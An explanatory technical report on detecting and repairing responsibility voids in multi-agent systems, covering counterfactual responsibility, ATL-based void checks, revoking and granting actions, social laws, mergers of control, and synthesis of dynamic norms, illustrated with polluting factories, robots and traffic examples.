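# Repairing multi-agent systems that leave no agent responsible for a bad outcome

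## What a responsibility void is and what counts as repairing it

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, such as people, firms, robots or programs, whose choices together determine what happens. Examples include a hiring committee and the cars at a junction. Such a system can produce a bad outcome that no single member had the power to prevent. Computer scientists and philosophers call such an outcome a responsibility void, or a responsibility gap, because nobody in particular is responsible for it.

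A designer can look for voids before any harm occurs. This requires a formal model of the system, which lists who can do what and when, and a void check, which tests whether any bad outcome the model allows is a void. If the system fails the check, the designer can change it, for instance by taking actions away from some agents, imposing rules, making the agents decide in a fixed order, or putting a supervisor over them. A change is a repair if the system then passes the check and is still fit for its purpose.

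Research on such repairs is recent, and few results address the design of void-free systems directly. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) distinguished three questions: whether systems without voids exist, how to verify that a given system has none, and how to design one. It addressed verification and left design to future work. Since then, *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) has studied laws that close voids, and *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) has given an algorithm that closes them by redistributing control. A much larger literature covers how to change a multi-agent system to meet an arbitrary goal stated in a logical language. Its results apply to voids if the language can express their absence, as the most common of these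 languages can.

The term "responsibility gap" is also used for cases where the agent who would normally bear responsibility lacks moral agency, as a small child, an animal, or (on many accounts) an AI system does. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) distinguishes that use from the one here. Redesigning who can do what does not close this second kind of gap. A system may pass the void check because one of its programs had the power to stop the harm, but whether anyone can sensibly blame a program would still be an open question. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, the responsibility of artificial agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

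### Two factories and a river

The standard example goes back to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the version used here. Factories A and B stand on a river. Each holds 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg in the river is enough to kill the fish. Each factory dumps either all of its pollutant or none, and the two decide at the same time, without knowing each other's choice. A profile lists A's choice and then B's, with 1 for dumping and 0 for not dumping. The fish survive under (0,0) and die under (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1).

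Most work on responsibility voids starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in 1969 and constructed cases in which it seems to give the wrong answer. Computer scientists have interpreted "could have done otherwise" strictly. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent had, at some point, a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the other agents did.

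If factory A dumps, the fish die. If A holds back but B dumps, they still die, and A cannot stop B. So A has no choice that guarantees the fish survive, and neither does B. Neither factory is counterfactually responsible for the deaths in any of the three bad profiles, so all three are voids.

This is fairly easy to accept for (1,1), since the other manager's 20 kg would have been enough to kill the fish in each case. It is harder to accept for (1,0), where only A dumped and the fish would be alive if A had not. A is still not responsible under the definition, because it depends on what B could have done rather than what B did.

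The result depends on the quantities, as two variants from the same paper show.

| Stock of A | Stock of B | Profiles that kill the fish | Counterfactually responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | (1,0), (1,1) | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | (1,1) | A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | nobody |

With 10 kg each, either factory can save the fish by holding back, so both are responsible if both dump. When two or more agents are each responsible for an outcome, this is called *diffusion of responsibility*. Raising the amount to 20 kg each creates a void because each factory can then kill the fish alone, which leaves the other unable to save them.

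"Responsible" is a technical term here. Jiang and Naumov illustrate it with a careful driver who brakes at a yellow light and is then struck from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop. Although a court might well disagree, the definition makes the careful driver responsible, because driving on would have guaranteed that there was no collision. The lorry driver is not responsible, having had no way to guarantee that.

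### Game structures and strategies

With more agents and more steps, checking the cases by hand soon becomes impractical, so the check needs a model that a program can search. The usual one is a *concurrent game structure*. In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) build it from four parts: a finite set of states; a labelling, which lists the basic facts true in each state; a function that gives every agent in every state a non-empty set of available actions; and a transition function, which determines the next state for every combination of actions.

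The river example has five states. In the start state, each factory can choose 0 or 1. The four action profiles lead to four different end states, where the only action is to wait, which leaves the system in the same state. The label *bad* is true in the three end states with dead fish.

A strategy is a plan that picks one action for each state. If some agents settle on strategies and the rest remain free, the system can still follow several paths, where a path is an infinite sequence of states. Agents can guarantee a result if they have strategies that make it hold on every path that remains possible.

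Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, is a language for statements of this kind. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced it to describe only the paths that are possible results of a game. Its characteristic formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have strategies that guarantee φ, whatever everyone else does. A temporal operator follows the brackets. G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "in the next state", while φ U ψ means that ψ eventually holds and φ holds at every state until then.

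### The void check as a formula

In ATL the void check is this formula, which a program evaluates in the start state:

¬⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩((⋀ₐ ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬bad) U bad)

It is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬bad: agent a, acting alone, can keep the system out of bad states for ever. This is the power that counterfactual responsibility requires.
- ⋀ₐ ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬bad: the large ∧ runs over all agents, so in the present state no agent has that power. Call such a state helpless.
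- (…) U bad: the path arrives at a bad state, and every state before it was helpless.
- ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩: Agt is the set of all agents. Once everybody has settled on a strategy only one path is left, so the operator here amounts to "there is a possible path such that".
- ¬ at the front: there is no such path.

So the formula is true, and the system passes, when every possible path to harm goes through at least one state in which some agent could have ruled the harm out. In the river example, the start state is helpless because neither factory has a safe choice there, and a single step leads from it to dead fish. The path to any one of the three bad end states therefore makes the formula false.

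The check has to cover the paths to an outcome, not just the outcome itself, because the same outcome can be a void when reached one way but not another. Naumov and Tao give the example of a Senate with two members and a Vice President who votes only to break a tie. Suppose that rejecting a bill would be the bad outcome. If both senators vote against it, the bill fails and nobody is responsible, because neither senator could have passed it alone and the Vice President never got a vote. If the senators split and the Vice President then votes against it, the bill also fails, but the Vice President is responsible, having had the power to pass it.

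The formula is this report's translation of Naumov and Tao's definition into ATL. They work with trees of decisions and, for each agent and each of two outcomes, find the set of points from which the agent can force that outcome. They build the set backwards, starting with the end points that have the outcome and adding a decision point whenever the agent has an action there that leads only to points already in the set. An agent is responsible at an end point if the path to it passes through a decision point from which that agent could have forced the opposite outcome. On a finite tree, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G¬bad means the same as "a can force the harmless outcome", so the formula describes exactly their responsibility gap for the bad outcome. In a structure with loops, looping forever without harm counts as avoiding it, as it does for Mohsen and Naumov.

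Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) set a precedent for the inner part of the formula in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, which expresses responsibility in ATL. Under their definition, a group is responsible for φ, given what has happened, if φ is now true, the group could at some earlier state have guaranteed that φ stays false, and no smaller part of the group could have. They also proved that a group is responsible in hindsight exactly when it had the corresponding forward-looking power at some state along the way. A designer can therefore run the check on a model before anyone has acted.

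We set aside two complications for now. When agents do not see everything, an agent should count as responsible only if it also knew which strategy would work (epistemic responsibility). The amount of computation the check needs depends heavily on how compactly the model is written.

### One outcome or both

The formula is a *one-sided* check because it covers only bad outcomes. Naumov and Tao use a *two-sided* condition, calling a system gap-free only if every end point has someone responsible for it, whichever way the decision went.

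The launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles, which Naumov and Tao use as an illustration, passes a one-sided check with "launch" as the bad outcome but fails a two-sided one. The President authorises a launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. If they aren't launched, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. The same is true of the factories with 10 kg each. Both are responsible if the fish die, but neither is responsible if the fish survive, since neither could have killed them alone.

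Naumov and Tao proved that if the decision has two possible results and every agent sees everything, a system is gap-free in the two-sided sense if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that on every path there is a point at which one agent can force either result. Under those conditions, repairing a void in the two-sided sense requires handing the whole decision to one agent at some point. The theorem does not apply to the one-sided check, under which the 10 kg factories have no void even though they have no dictator. It also fails once there is a third possible result, because an agent may then be able to block each result without being able to force any.

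The right check depends on whether one outcome is clearly bad. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) gives the example of a bill before the US Congress. People disagree about whether passing or rejecting it would be the mistake, so it makes sense to want somebody answerable either way. In the factory example, nobody disputes that dead fish are the bad outcome. Mohsen and Naumov likewise count only harmful end states. Jiang and Naumov build the distinction between good and bad outcomes into their model with a formula that marks which profiles are acceptable, which for the factories is ¬(pₐ ∨ p_b), "neither factory pollutes".

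Even a one-sided check can miss a responsibility void if the harm is defined too narrowly. Mohsen and Naumov consider three factories around three lakes. Each factory must dump into one of the two lakes it borders, and two loads kill the fish in a lake. If the designer defines the harm as dead fish in Lake B, either factory on that lake can prevent it by dumping into its other lake, so the check passes. If the harm is dead fish in any lake, no factory can guarantee preventing it when all three choose at once. The narrow definition hides this void because a factory that avoids Lake B can still help kill the fish in another lake.

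### How much depends on the definition of responsibility

A good deal of the literature would not acquit factory A under (1,0). Naumov (2026) counts an agent as responsible if it is counterfactually responsible *or* if it "saw to" the harm, which means that its action made the harm unavoidable whatever the others did. Under this definition, the river example has no void. Dumping 20 kg kills the fish whatever the other factory does, so A is responsible under (1,0), B under (0,1), and both under (1,1).

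Responsibility voids still occur under the broader definition, but in different cases. In Naumov's version with three factories, which hold 20, 10 and 10 kg of pollutant and decide simultaneously, the two small factories can together kill the fish. Neither guaranteed that outcome by itself, and neither could have prevented it by itself, because the large factory might have dumped its 20 kg.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers systems with chance, uses a broader definition. An agent is responsible if the choices of some group of other agents left the outcome open and adding this agent's choice made it certain. Without chance, this definition rules out voids. Every avoidable outcome has such an agent, because if the agents' actual choices are fixed one after another, the outcome must at some point turn from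 open to certain. Yazdanpanah and colleagues instead accept that sometimes only a group is responsible. They divide the responsibility among its members by the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory for sharing a total according to what each member contributes. In the river example, the responsible group is A and B together, and each would get half.

These proposals are reasonable ways to decide whom to blame afterwards. They are less useful for testing a design, because if a definition always yields a culprit, even a system in which no single agent could have prevented the bad outcome will pass. The counterfactual definition has the advantage that it depends on what agents have the power to do, which a designer can change. Under this definition, "the river has a void" means "no single factory could have made sure that the fish live", and somebody who wants only a culprit may fairly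 reply that this river needs no repair.

### What a repair has to achieve

When the formula is false, some path runs through helpless states and ends in harm. A repair can remove such a path by making the harm unreachable or by giving some agent, at some point before the harm, the power to prevent it.

Shi and Naumov studied two properties of laws, which they treat as sets of forbidden actions. A law is *useful* if the harm cannot occur while everyone obeys it, and *gap-free* if somebody is responsible whenever the harm does occur. In their example, three factories must each dump once in every three-day cycle, and the fish die only if all three dump on the same day. With no law there is a void, because no factory can guarantee that the fish survive by its own choice of day. A law that forbids the first factory to dump on day 1, the second on day 2 and the third on day 3 is useful, because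 all three can never dump on the same day. Forbidding only the first factory to dump on day 1 is enough to make a law gap-free. The factories may still kill the fish by all dumping on day 2 or all on day 3, but the second and third would then be responsible, because each could have prevented it by choosing day 1.

Every useful law is gap-free, but the example shows that a gap-free law need not be useful. Shi and Naumov argue for accepting the weaker property because it forbids less and leaves the factories room to agree on a schedule among themselves. A system repaired with a law that is only gap-free can still produce the harm, and it is safer only to the extent that the agent with the power to prevent the harm uses that power. Shi and Naumov also hold lawbreakers responsible, so in their setting a void can close because an agent broke a rule. The ATL formula does not include this source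 of responsibility.

A repair can make the harm unreachable, and so make the formula true, simply by preventing anything from happening. Shi and Naumov observe that a law forbidding every action counts as useful, and hence as gap-free, which is one reason they look for laws with as few prohibitions as possible. The game structures of Galimullin and colleagues exclude this extreme case because every agent keeps at least one action in every state. That offers little protection, since the river example still satisfies the formula if each factory's only action is "hold back".

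A repair therefore has to meet a second list of requirements, stating what the system must still be able to do, and the model has to represent whatever these requirements mention. The two-factory model does not yet represent why a factory might need to get rid of 20 kg of waste, since dumping appears in it only as a way to kill fish. A designer who cares about production would add a label for "the waste is gone" and require that some path reach it with the fish alive. A ban on dumping would then no longer count as a repair, and neither would any other change that only removes actions, because any single load exceeds 15 kg. A repair is then a change after which the system passes the void check and meets all of these requirements.

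The opposite shortcut is to put one agent in charge of everything. Jiang and Naumov point out that this dictator is always the one responsible agent, so no voids remain. Naumov (2026) expects that many people would reject this solution, and suggests that a repair might also have to make every agent responsible in at least one possible outcome, so that each has a stake.

The literature disagrees on whether a repair should also avoid diffusion. Jiang and Naumov count diffusion as a defect because the agents blame one another in a circle or, like bystanders, each leave it to the others to step in. Mohsen and Naumov want more of it. Their "peer k-oversight" requires at least k responsible agents for every harmful outcome, so that if one agent fails or goes rogue, another can still prevent the harm. A single responsible agent is better if agents are likely to shirk when they know somebody else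 could act, while a second is worth having if they are willing but unreliable, which is how Mohsen and Naumov describe AI agents. The designer has to decide which description fits before choosing a repair.

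## Taking away, granting and reassigning actions

Whether an agent can prevent a harm depends on the actions available to it and to everyone else, so the most direct repair is to change which actions each agent has. Galimullin and colleagues developed a logic for such changes, ATL with Dynamic Actions (ATL-D), which adds two operators to ATL. They had in mind household robots that gain and lose skills, and they do not discuss voids. But the void check is an ATL formula, so a designer can use their operators to test whether a system would pass the check after a given change.

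### Grants and revocations

An update consists of a condition, an action and a group of agents. The grant [φ : α → C]⁺ gives action α to the agents in group C in every state where φ is true, and the revocation [φ : α → C]⁻ takes it from them in those states. The formula after the brackets describes the updated system. If *check* stands for the void check, then [⊤ : dump → {A}]⁻ *check* means that the river example passes the check once factory A can no longer dump. This revocation applies in every state because the condition ⊤ is always true.

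Granting an agent a new action makes sense only if the model already specifies what that action would do. In ATL-D, the transition function therefore covers every combination of actions, including those that some agent cannot currently perform, and a grant makes existing transitions available. The designer has to think of every grantable action in advance. Galimullin and colleagues leave the granting of entirely new actions to future work.

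A revocation must leave every agent at least one action in every state. In ATL-D, if a revocation would remove all of an agent's actions in some state, the agent keeps all of them there. An alternative would be to remove only some of those actions, but then someone would have to rank them.

Because of this rule, revoking actions together can have a different effect from revoking them one after another. Revoking "dump" and "hold back" from factory A in a single update changes nothing, because A has no other actions. If the designer revokes "dump" first and "hold back" second, only the second revocation fails, and A can no longer dump.

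In the paper's example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a ring of three areas: a salon, a warm balcony, and the room of Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. They start in the salon, where Bob's room is one step to the right or two steps to the left, through the balcony. The tank is so heavy that it moves only if both robots go the same way. The first robot can go left or right, but the second cannot turn and can only go left, so they have to cross the balcony, where the heat is bad for the tank. Granting "right" to the second robot lets them reach Bob in one step. They could still choose the balcony route, so Galimullin and colleagues also revoke "left" from the first robot everywhere except in Bob's room. With both changes, the tank cannot reach the balcony before it reaches Bob.

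The revocation also affects what the second robot can guarantee, which matters for voids. After the grant alone, neither robot could guarantee the delivery, because the other might pull the opposite way. Once the first robot can only go right from the salon, the second can guarantee the delivery by going right as well.

Galimullin and colleagues proved that when the model lists its states one by one, evaluating an ATL-D formula to test a proposed change takes polynomial time, as evaluation does for plain ATL, but finding a suitable change of limited size is NP-complete. They also proved that some properties a formula can express with grants have no equivalent that uses only revocations, and vice versa.

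### Social laws as revocations

Researchers studied bans on actions, called social laws, long before ATL-D. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007) defined a social law as a goal together with a list of the actions each agent must not take in each state. Implementing the law deletes every transition that involves a prohibited action, and the law is effective if the goal then holds in every state the system can reach.

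ATL-D cannot express all such laws directly, because its updates select states by a formula, while a list of prohibitions can treat two states differently even if no formula distinguishes them. Galimullin and colleagues solve this by giving each state of a finite model its own label. They proved that every law of the 2007 kind then corresponds to a revocation, and that the law is effective exactly when the goal always holds after the revocation.

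Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, instead attach a formula to an action, and an agent may take the action only in states where the formula is true. The equivalent revocation removes the action wherever the negation of the formula is true. Their last-action rule resembles the one in ATL-D. If a law forbids everything an agent could do in some state, it does not apply to that agent there. Earlier laws of this type could refer only to basic facts about a state, such as whether a light is red. Galimullin and Kuijer allow any ATL formula, so a law can also refer to what agents have the power to do.

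That is useful for voids, although neither paper mentions them. A designer could ban factory A from dumping only in helpless states, those in which no agent can rule out the harm by itself. If each factory has 20 kg, the start state is helpless, so A may not dump. If either or both have 10 kg, some agent can already save the fish, so the law doesn't restrict A.

Suppose the designer imposes this law on both factories. If the two bans take effect together, both factories lose "dump", because the start state was helpless when the law was applied. If the ban on A comes first, the start state is no longer helpless when the ban on B takes effect, so B keeps its action. Galimullin and Kuijer have a separate way of combining laws for each case. The sequential way is better here for a designer who wants to close the void with as few bans as possible.

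### What the changes do to the river

Revoking "dump" from A leaves two profiles, (0,0) and (0,1). B can now keep the fish alive by holding back, so B is responsible under (0,1), the only bad profile left. This closes the responsibility void, although the fish can still die.

A stock limit changes how much a factory can dump. ATL-D can express this limit if the model has separate actions for dumping 10 kg and 20 kg. The limit then revokes "dump 20" and grants "dump 10". Revoking "dump 20" removes the void, and granting "dump 10" lets the factory keep dumping some waste. Granting "dump 10" to both factories without revoking anything would not remove the void, since either could still dump 20 kg.

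One can therefore read the variants with smaller stocks in Jiang and Naumov as repairs to the river example. Limiting only B's stock makes A responsible, because A no longer has to guard against what B might do.

Granting an action can also close the void by itself if the new action is safe whatever the others do. Suppose B gains an action "treat", which neutralises the waste from both factories before it reaches the fish. B can then always save the fish. The table compares the four changes, each applied to the river with 20 kg at each factory.

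| Change | Bad profiles left | Responsible | Can any waste go while the fish live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loses "dump" | (0,1) | B | no |
| B's stock falls to 10 kg | (1,0), (1,1) | A | yes, B's 10 kg |
| Both stocks fall to 10 kg | (1,1) | A and B | yes, 10 kg from one factory |
| B gains "treat" | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | B | yes, all of it |

The first change closes the void, but it is not a repair if the system must still let a factory dispose of waste. The treatment plant does best on disposal, but it assigns responsibility oddly. If A dumps and B merely holds back, B alone is responsible for the dead fish, because B could have cleaned up after A and A could not have protected the fish from B. A stock limit is the better choice for anyone who wants the polluter to be responsible for the pollution.

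### Repairs that open new voids

The same kinds of change can also make a system that passes the check fail it. In Yellow Light, Jiang and Naumov's example of the careful driver and the lorry, each driver chooses between "brake" and "continue". There is no void because the front driver can prevent the collision by continuing.

A road authority might revoke "continue" from the front driver as an apparent safety measure, for example by requiring cars to brake automatically at a yellow light. The front driver would then have only "brake" left, and the lorry would hit the car whatever the lorry driver did. This is an extreme case, since the two drivers could not avoid the collision even by acting together.

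In the river example, granting an action can create a responsibility void even when the harm is still avoidable. Factory A starts with 20 kg and factory B with 10 kg. B's stock then rises to 20 kg, which in ATL-D amounts to granting B the action "dump 20". A can no longer save the fish by itself, and neither can B, so there is a void, although the fish would survive if both factories held back.

Both cases follow from the definition of a guarantee. An agent can guarantee an outcome if at least one of its strategies works against every combination of choices by the others. Taking an action from an agent leaves it fewer strategies, so it may lose guarantees and cannot gain any. The others then have fewer choices to guard against, so they may gain guarantees and cannot lose any. Granting an action has the opposite effects. When A lost "dump", it lost nothing it needed to protect the fish, and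 B gained a guarantee. When the front driver lost "continue", the system lost its only safe action, and the lorry driver had no action that could replace it.

This gives a quick test for some revocations. Suppose a system passes the void check and the designer then takes an action from one agent. If that agent can still rule out the harm in every state where it could before, the system still passes. Every remaining path to harm existed before the change, so it contains a state where some agent could rule out the harm. Whichever agent could do so before still can, because the change removes no guarantees from the other agents and, by assumption, none from the restricted one.

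Granting actions needs more care because a new action can undo other agents' guarantees and also open a new path to harm. Designers should rerun the full check after every change, including changes that seem only to restrict what agents can do.

Shi and Naumov found a related effect in laws that close voids. Lifting a ban can bring back a safe action. In their three-day dumping cycle, the fish die if all three factories dump on the same day, and forbidding only the first factory to dump on day 1 closes the void. If the ban covers all three factories, each must choose day 2 or day 3, and whichever it chooses, the other two may choose the same day. No factory then has a safe action, so the void returns. Lifting the ban for any one of the three closes the void again.

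The ban that fails is also the one that treats all the factories alike. In Shi and Naumov's formal model, a law must forbid an action to everyone who has it or to no one, which they regard as a form of fairness. If both river factories share one action called "dump", the law cannot forbid it to A alone. The designer can avoid this by treating A's dumping and B's dumping as different actions, but the factories are then no longer treated alike.

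### Bans that agents can break

A revocation in ATL-D is a regimented norm, meaning it is built into the system and nobody can break it. For factory A, it would be like welding the outlet pipe shut. If the ban is only a written rule, A can still dump, and B's guarantee holds only while A complies.

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, studied which agents must comply for a set of bans to achieve its goal. They call a group sufficient if the bans work whenever everyone in the group complies, whatever the other agents do. In their example, four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Person *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. The rule is that anyone who holds everything they need must release it at their next turn, and the goal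 is that everyone keeps getting what they need.

It is enough for *a*, *b* and either *c* or *d* to comply. Although only *a* and *b* compete for the printer, their compliance alone is not enough, because *c* and *d* might each keep a scanner for ever.

Ågotnes and colleagues showed that greater compliance with bans can defeat a goal that requires something to remain *possible*. Bans remove transitions, and if more agents obey, the bans may remove the transition that the possibility depends on. In the river example, each factory has 10 kg of waste, all dumping is banned, and the goal is that some waste can leave while the fish live. The system meets this goal if only A obeys, because B can dump its 10 kg harmlessly, but not if both obey, because then no waste can leave.

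The result of the void check also depends on which agents obey the ban. Under the earlier rule that none of the three factories may dump on day 1, there is no void if only one or two factories obey, because a factory that ignores the rule can use day 1 as its safe day. If all three obey, the void returns. Full compliance is therefore not always the best case, and a designer who relies on a ban that agents can ignore should run the check for each group of agents that might comply.

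### Changing who controls the decisions

The designer can also keep every action and change who chooses it. Mohsen and Naumov studied this directly for voids, using their example of three lakes, where two loads in the same lake kill its fish. Factory F1 can dump into Lake A or B, F2 into B or C, and F3 into C or A. The factories now choose in that order, and each sees the earlier choices.

A void remains if each factory decides for itself. If F1 dumps into A and F2 into C, both of F3's lakes already hold a load, so F3 will kill fish whichever one it uses. Neither F1 nor F2 could have protected all the lakes alone.

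If one company takes over F1 and F2, it can put their loads into lakes A and B, but F3 may still dump into A. The company therefore cannot guarantee that the fish live, and the void remains. If a company takes over F2 and F3 instead, it sees where F1 dumps and can always send its own two loads to the other two lakes. Because this company can prevent the harm from the start, it is responsible whenever fish die, which closes the void.

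A merger may fail to help, as the first one does, but it cannot create a void. The merged company can do everything its parts could do, and the remaining agents face the same possible choices as before, so nobody loses a guarantee. This makes mergers safer than grants or revocations, though they concentrate power. With only two factories on the river, the one possible merger closes the void, but it puts a single owner in charge of everything and does not improve waste disposal.

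Mohsen and Naumov also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable distribution of control or shows that none exists. It works on a graph of decision points and assigns each point a number, which they call its irrecoverability index:

1. Harmful end points get 0, and so does every point from which harm is inevitable.
2. A point gets 1 if it does not have 0 already and either has a move to a point numbered 0 or leads inevitably to points numbered 0 or 1.
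3. The algorithm continues in the same way with 2, 3 and so on. Points that never receive a number, including the harmless end points, count as infinite.

No single move can lower the index by more than one, and at every decision point some move does not lower it at all. A path from a start point with index 2 to a harmful end must therefore include a drop from 2 to 1 and another from 1 to 0. The algorithm gives one agent every point with index 2 and another agent every point with index 1. Either agent can prevent the harm alone by never making a move that lowers the index. In general, if every start point has index at least *k*, then *k* agents are enough to ensure that any harm has *k* responsible agents. If some start point has a lower index, no distribution of control can ensure this.

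Their six-factory example has two such agents. Each of the three lakes borders four factories, and four loads kill the fish in a lake. One agent controls the first three factories and the other controls the last three. If either agent puts one of its loads into each lake, the other can add at most two to any lake, so each agent can keep the fish alive without the other's help.

Closing a void requires only *k* = 1, but with that value the algorithm comes close to appointing a dictator in small systems. If A and B on the river decide in turn, A's decision has index 1, and so does B's decision after A has held back, so a single agent gets both. With the three lakes, one agent gets every decision that still matters, although merging F2 and F3 would have closed the void and left F1 independent. In longer processes, only a small share of the decision points may have index 1. The designer can leave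 the rest with their existing owners, because the new agent's guarantee does not depend on who controls them.

The algorithm distributes decision points among agents regardless of who owns which factory, so it may give the same factory to one agent after some histories and to another after others. This is easier to arrange among programs than among companies.

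## Synthesising norms that depend on what has happened

A ban that depends only on the present state can forbid more than its purpose requires. If factory A may never dump, it can't do so even on days when factory B discharges nothing and the river could safely take A's waste. A less restrictive rule would forbid dumping only after somebody has dumped. The updates of Galimullin and colleagues can express such a rule only if the state records the earlier discharge. Otherwise the rule needs its own memory.

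A *dynamic norm* is a Mealy machine, a device with a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads the current state π of the system. If its internal state is q, it outputs illegal(q, π), the set of action-agent pairs that are illegal at that step, and moves to internal state η(q, π). A static norm is a machine with a single internal state. A rule that bars an agent from some action once an alarm has sounded twice needs three internal states, one for no alarms so far, one for a single alarm, and one for two or more.

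*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025) uses a road junction as an example. One car travels north and south, another east and west, and they crash if both go at once. The norm has two internal states, which alternate at every step and make "go" illegal first for one car and then for the other. The first car can now keep crossing without any risk of a crash, which it could not guarantee before. The norm's internal state records whose turn it is, which the cars' positions do not show.

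### From traffic laws to machines

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) gave the first formal treatment of norm synthesis, the task of finding a norm that achieves a given objective. It begins with robots that share a square grid and must not collide. One law makes every robot follow the same fixed route, which winds through the whole grid. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to visit almost every square to reach an adjacent one. A second law, for robots that can sense their neighbours, uses a coarser grid of one-way lanes and lets them plan much shorter routes.

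In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a law is a list of actions, each with a condition under which it is forbidden. The designer marks certain states as important, and a law is "useful" if every agent has a plan that is sure to take it from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do. (Shi and Naumov use the word in a different sense.) Shoham and Tennenholtz noticed that a stricter law helps an agent by making the others more predictable but hurts it by leaving it fewer actions. They proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, which means roughly that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

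These laws were static. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, gave norms internal states, on the ground that a society has different norms in peacetime and in wartime. They also showed that some objectives are out of reach without them. Suppose that one producer can serve one customer at a time, and two customers keep asking for the same goods. The designer wants every request to be met eventually. When both customers are waiting, a static norm can do one of three things:

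- It can forbid serving the first customer, who then waits for ever.
- It can forbid serving the second, with the same result for the second.
- It can forbid neither, in which case the producer may happen to choose the first customer every time.

A dynamic norm that keeps track of whose turn it is solves the problem.

Huang and colleagues stated objectives in CTL, a logic that can describe what happens on some or all paths but not which agent can bring it about, so it cannot express counterfactual responsibility. Perelli's *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) added strategies but assumed that the designer knows what each agent wants. Its norms create or remove Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy.

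Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (2022). Their objectives are formulas of ATL*, a version of ATL that allows any combination of temporal operators after the brackets. This suits voids because checking for them requires no information about what agents want.

| Work | Norms | Objective | Cost of synthesis in the worst case |
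|---|---|---|---|
| Shoham and Tennenholtz | static | every agent can get from any important state to any other | NP-complete |
| Huang and colleagues | dynamic | CTL formula | EXPTIME-complete |
| Perelli | dynamic | a property of some or all equilibria | 2EXPTIME-complete (some), within 3EXPTIME (all) |
| Alechina and colleagues | dynamic | ATL* formula | within 2EXPTIME or 3EXPTIME for the commonest objectives |

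All four approaches start from a model, whereas *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) starts from records of behaviour, each marked as meeting the objective or not. Such records are a poor basis for closing voids, because responsibility depends on what the factories could have done, and a record of dead fish shows only what they did.

### The normative agent

Alechina and colleagues reduce finding a norm to finding a strategy, which logicians already knew how to do. Their procedure has four steps.

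1. The designer writes the objective φ as an ATL* formula.
2. The program adds a "normative agent", numbered 0, to the model. Each action of agent 0 is a set of prohibitions, such as {(dump, A)}, and the empty set is one of them. The model copies the chosen set into the next state, where the other agents lose the actions it lists. Alechina and colleagues call the enlarged model the accessory game.
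3. The program looks for a strategy for agent 0 under which φ is true. This requires an extension of ATL*, called ATL* with strategy contexts, in which a strategy stays fixed once chosen while the program evaluates the rest of the formula. Without it, agent 0 could change the norm every time the formula turned to another agent.
4. If the program finds a strategy, it converts it into a norm. The strategy is already a Mealy machine that outputs sets of prohibitions, so the conversion mostly consists of reading these outputs as the norm's illegal pairs.

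Every norm also corresponds to a strategy of agent 0, so if the program finds no strategy, no norm of this kind can achieve the objective.

The paper's running example has two agents. Agent 1 can only wait, while agent 2 can wait or ask. If agent 2 asks, the next state is one of work, and if both wait, it is one of rest. The objective is that agent 1 gets two moments of rest in a row after every moment of work:

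⟨⟨1⟩⟩G(work → X(rest ∧ X rest))

Without a norm, the objective fails because agent 2 can ask at every step. A norm can fix this by making asking illegal for a while after each step where work is true. The paper's norm does this with three internal states, but under the paper's definitions it takes effect one step late. When work first becomes true, the norm is still in its initial state, where nothing is illegal, so agent 2 can immediately ask again.

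A machine with two internal states avoids the problem. In the first state, asking is illegal only if work is true now, and in that case the machine moves to the second state. In the second, asking is illegal for one more step, and then the machine returns to the first. The accessory game has a similar delay because agent 0's prohibitions take effect only in the next state. Letting agent 0 move just before the others at each step would remove this delay.

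A static norm could also meet this objective, by making asking illegal for ever. It must treat the first and second moments of rest the same, so it cannot ban asking until the second has passed and then let agent 2 ask again. The norm with memory can do this, so it protects agent 1's rest without ending agent 2's work.

### What the bounds mean

Alechina and colleagues single out two kinds of objective. A *strategic permission* gives agents an ability. It consists of formulas of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ joined by "and" or "or", where φ contains no further strategy brackets. Their example is that every ambulance can always park in its own space when it is ready to. A *strategic prohibition* denies agents an ability, for instance that a group of young offenders cannot organise a road race. It uses formulas of the form ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ.

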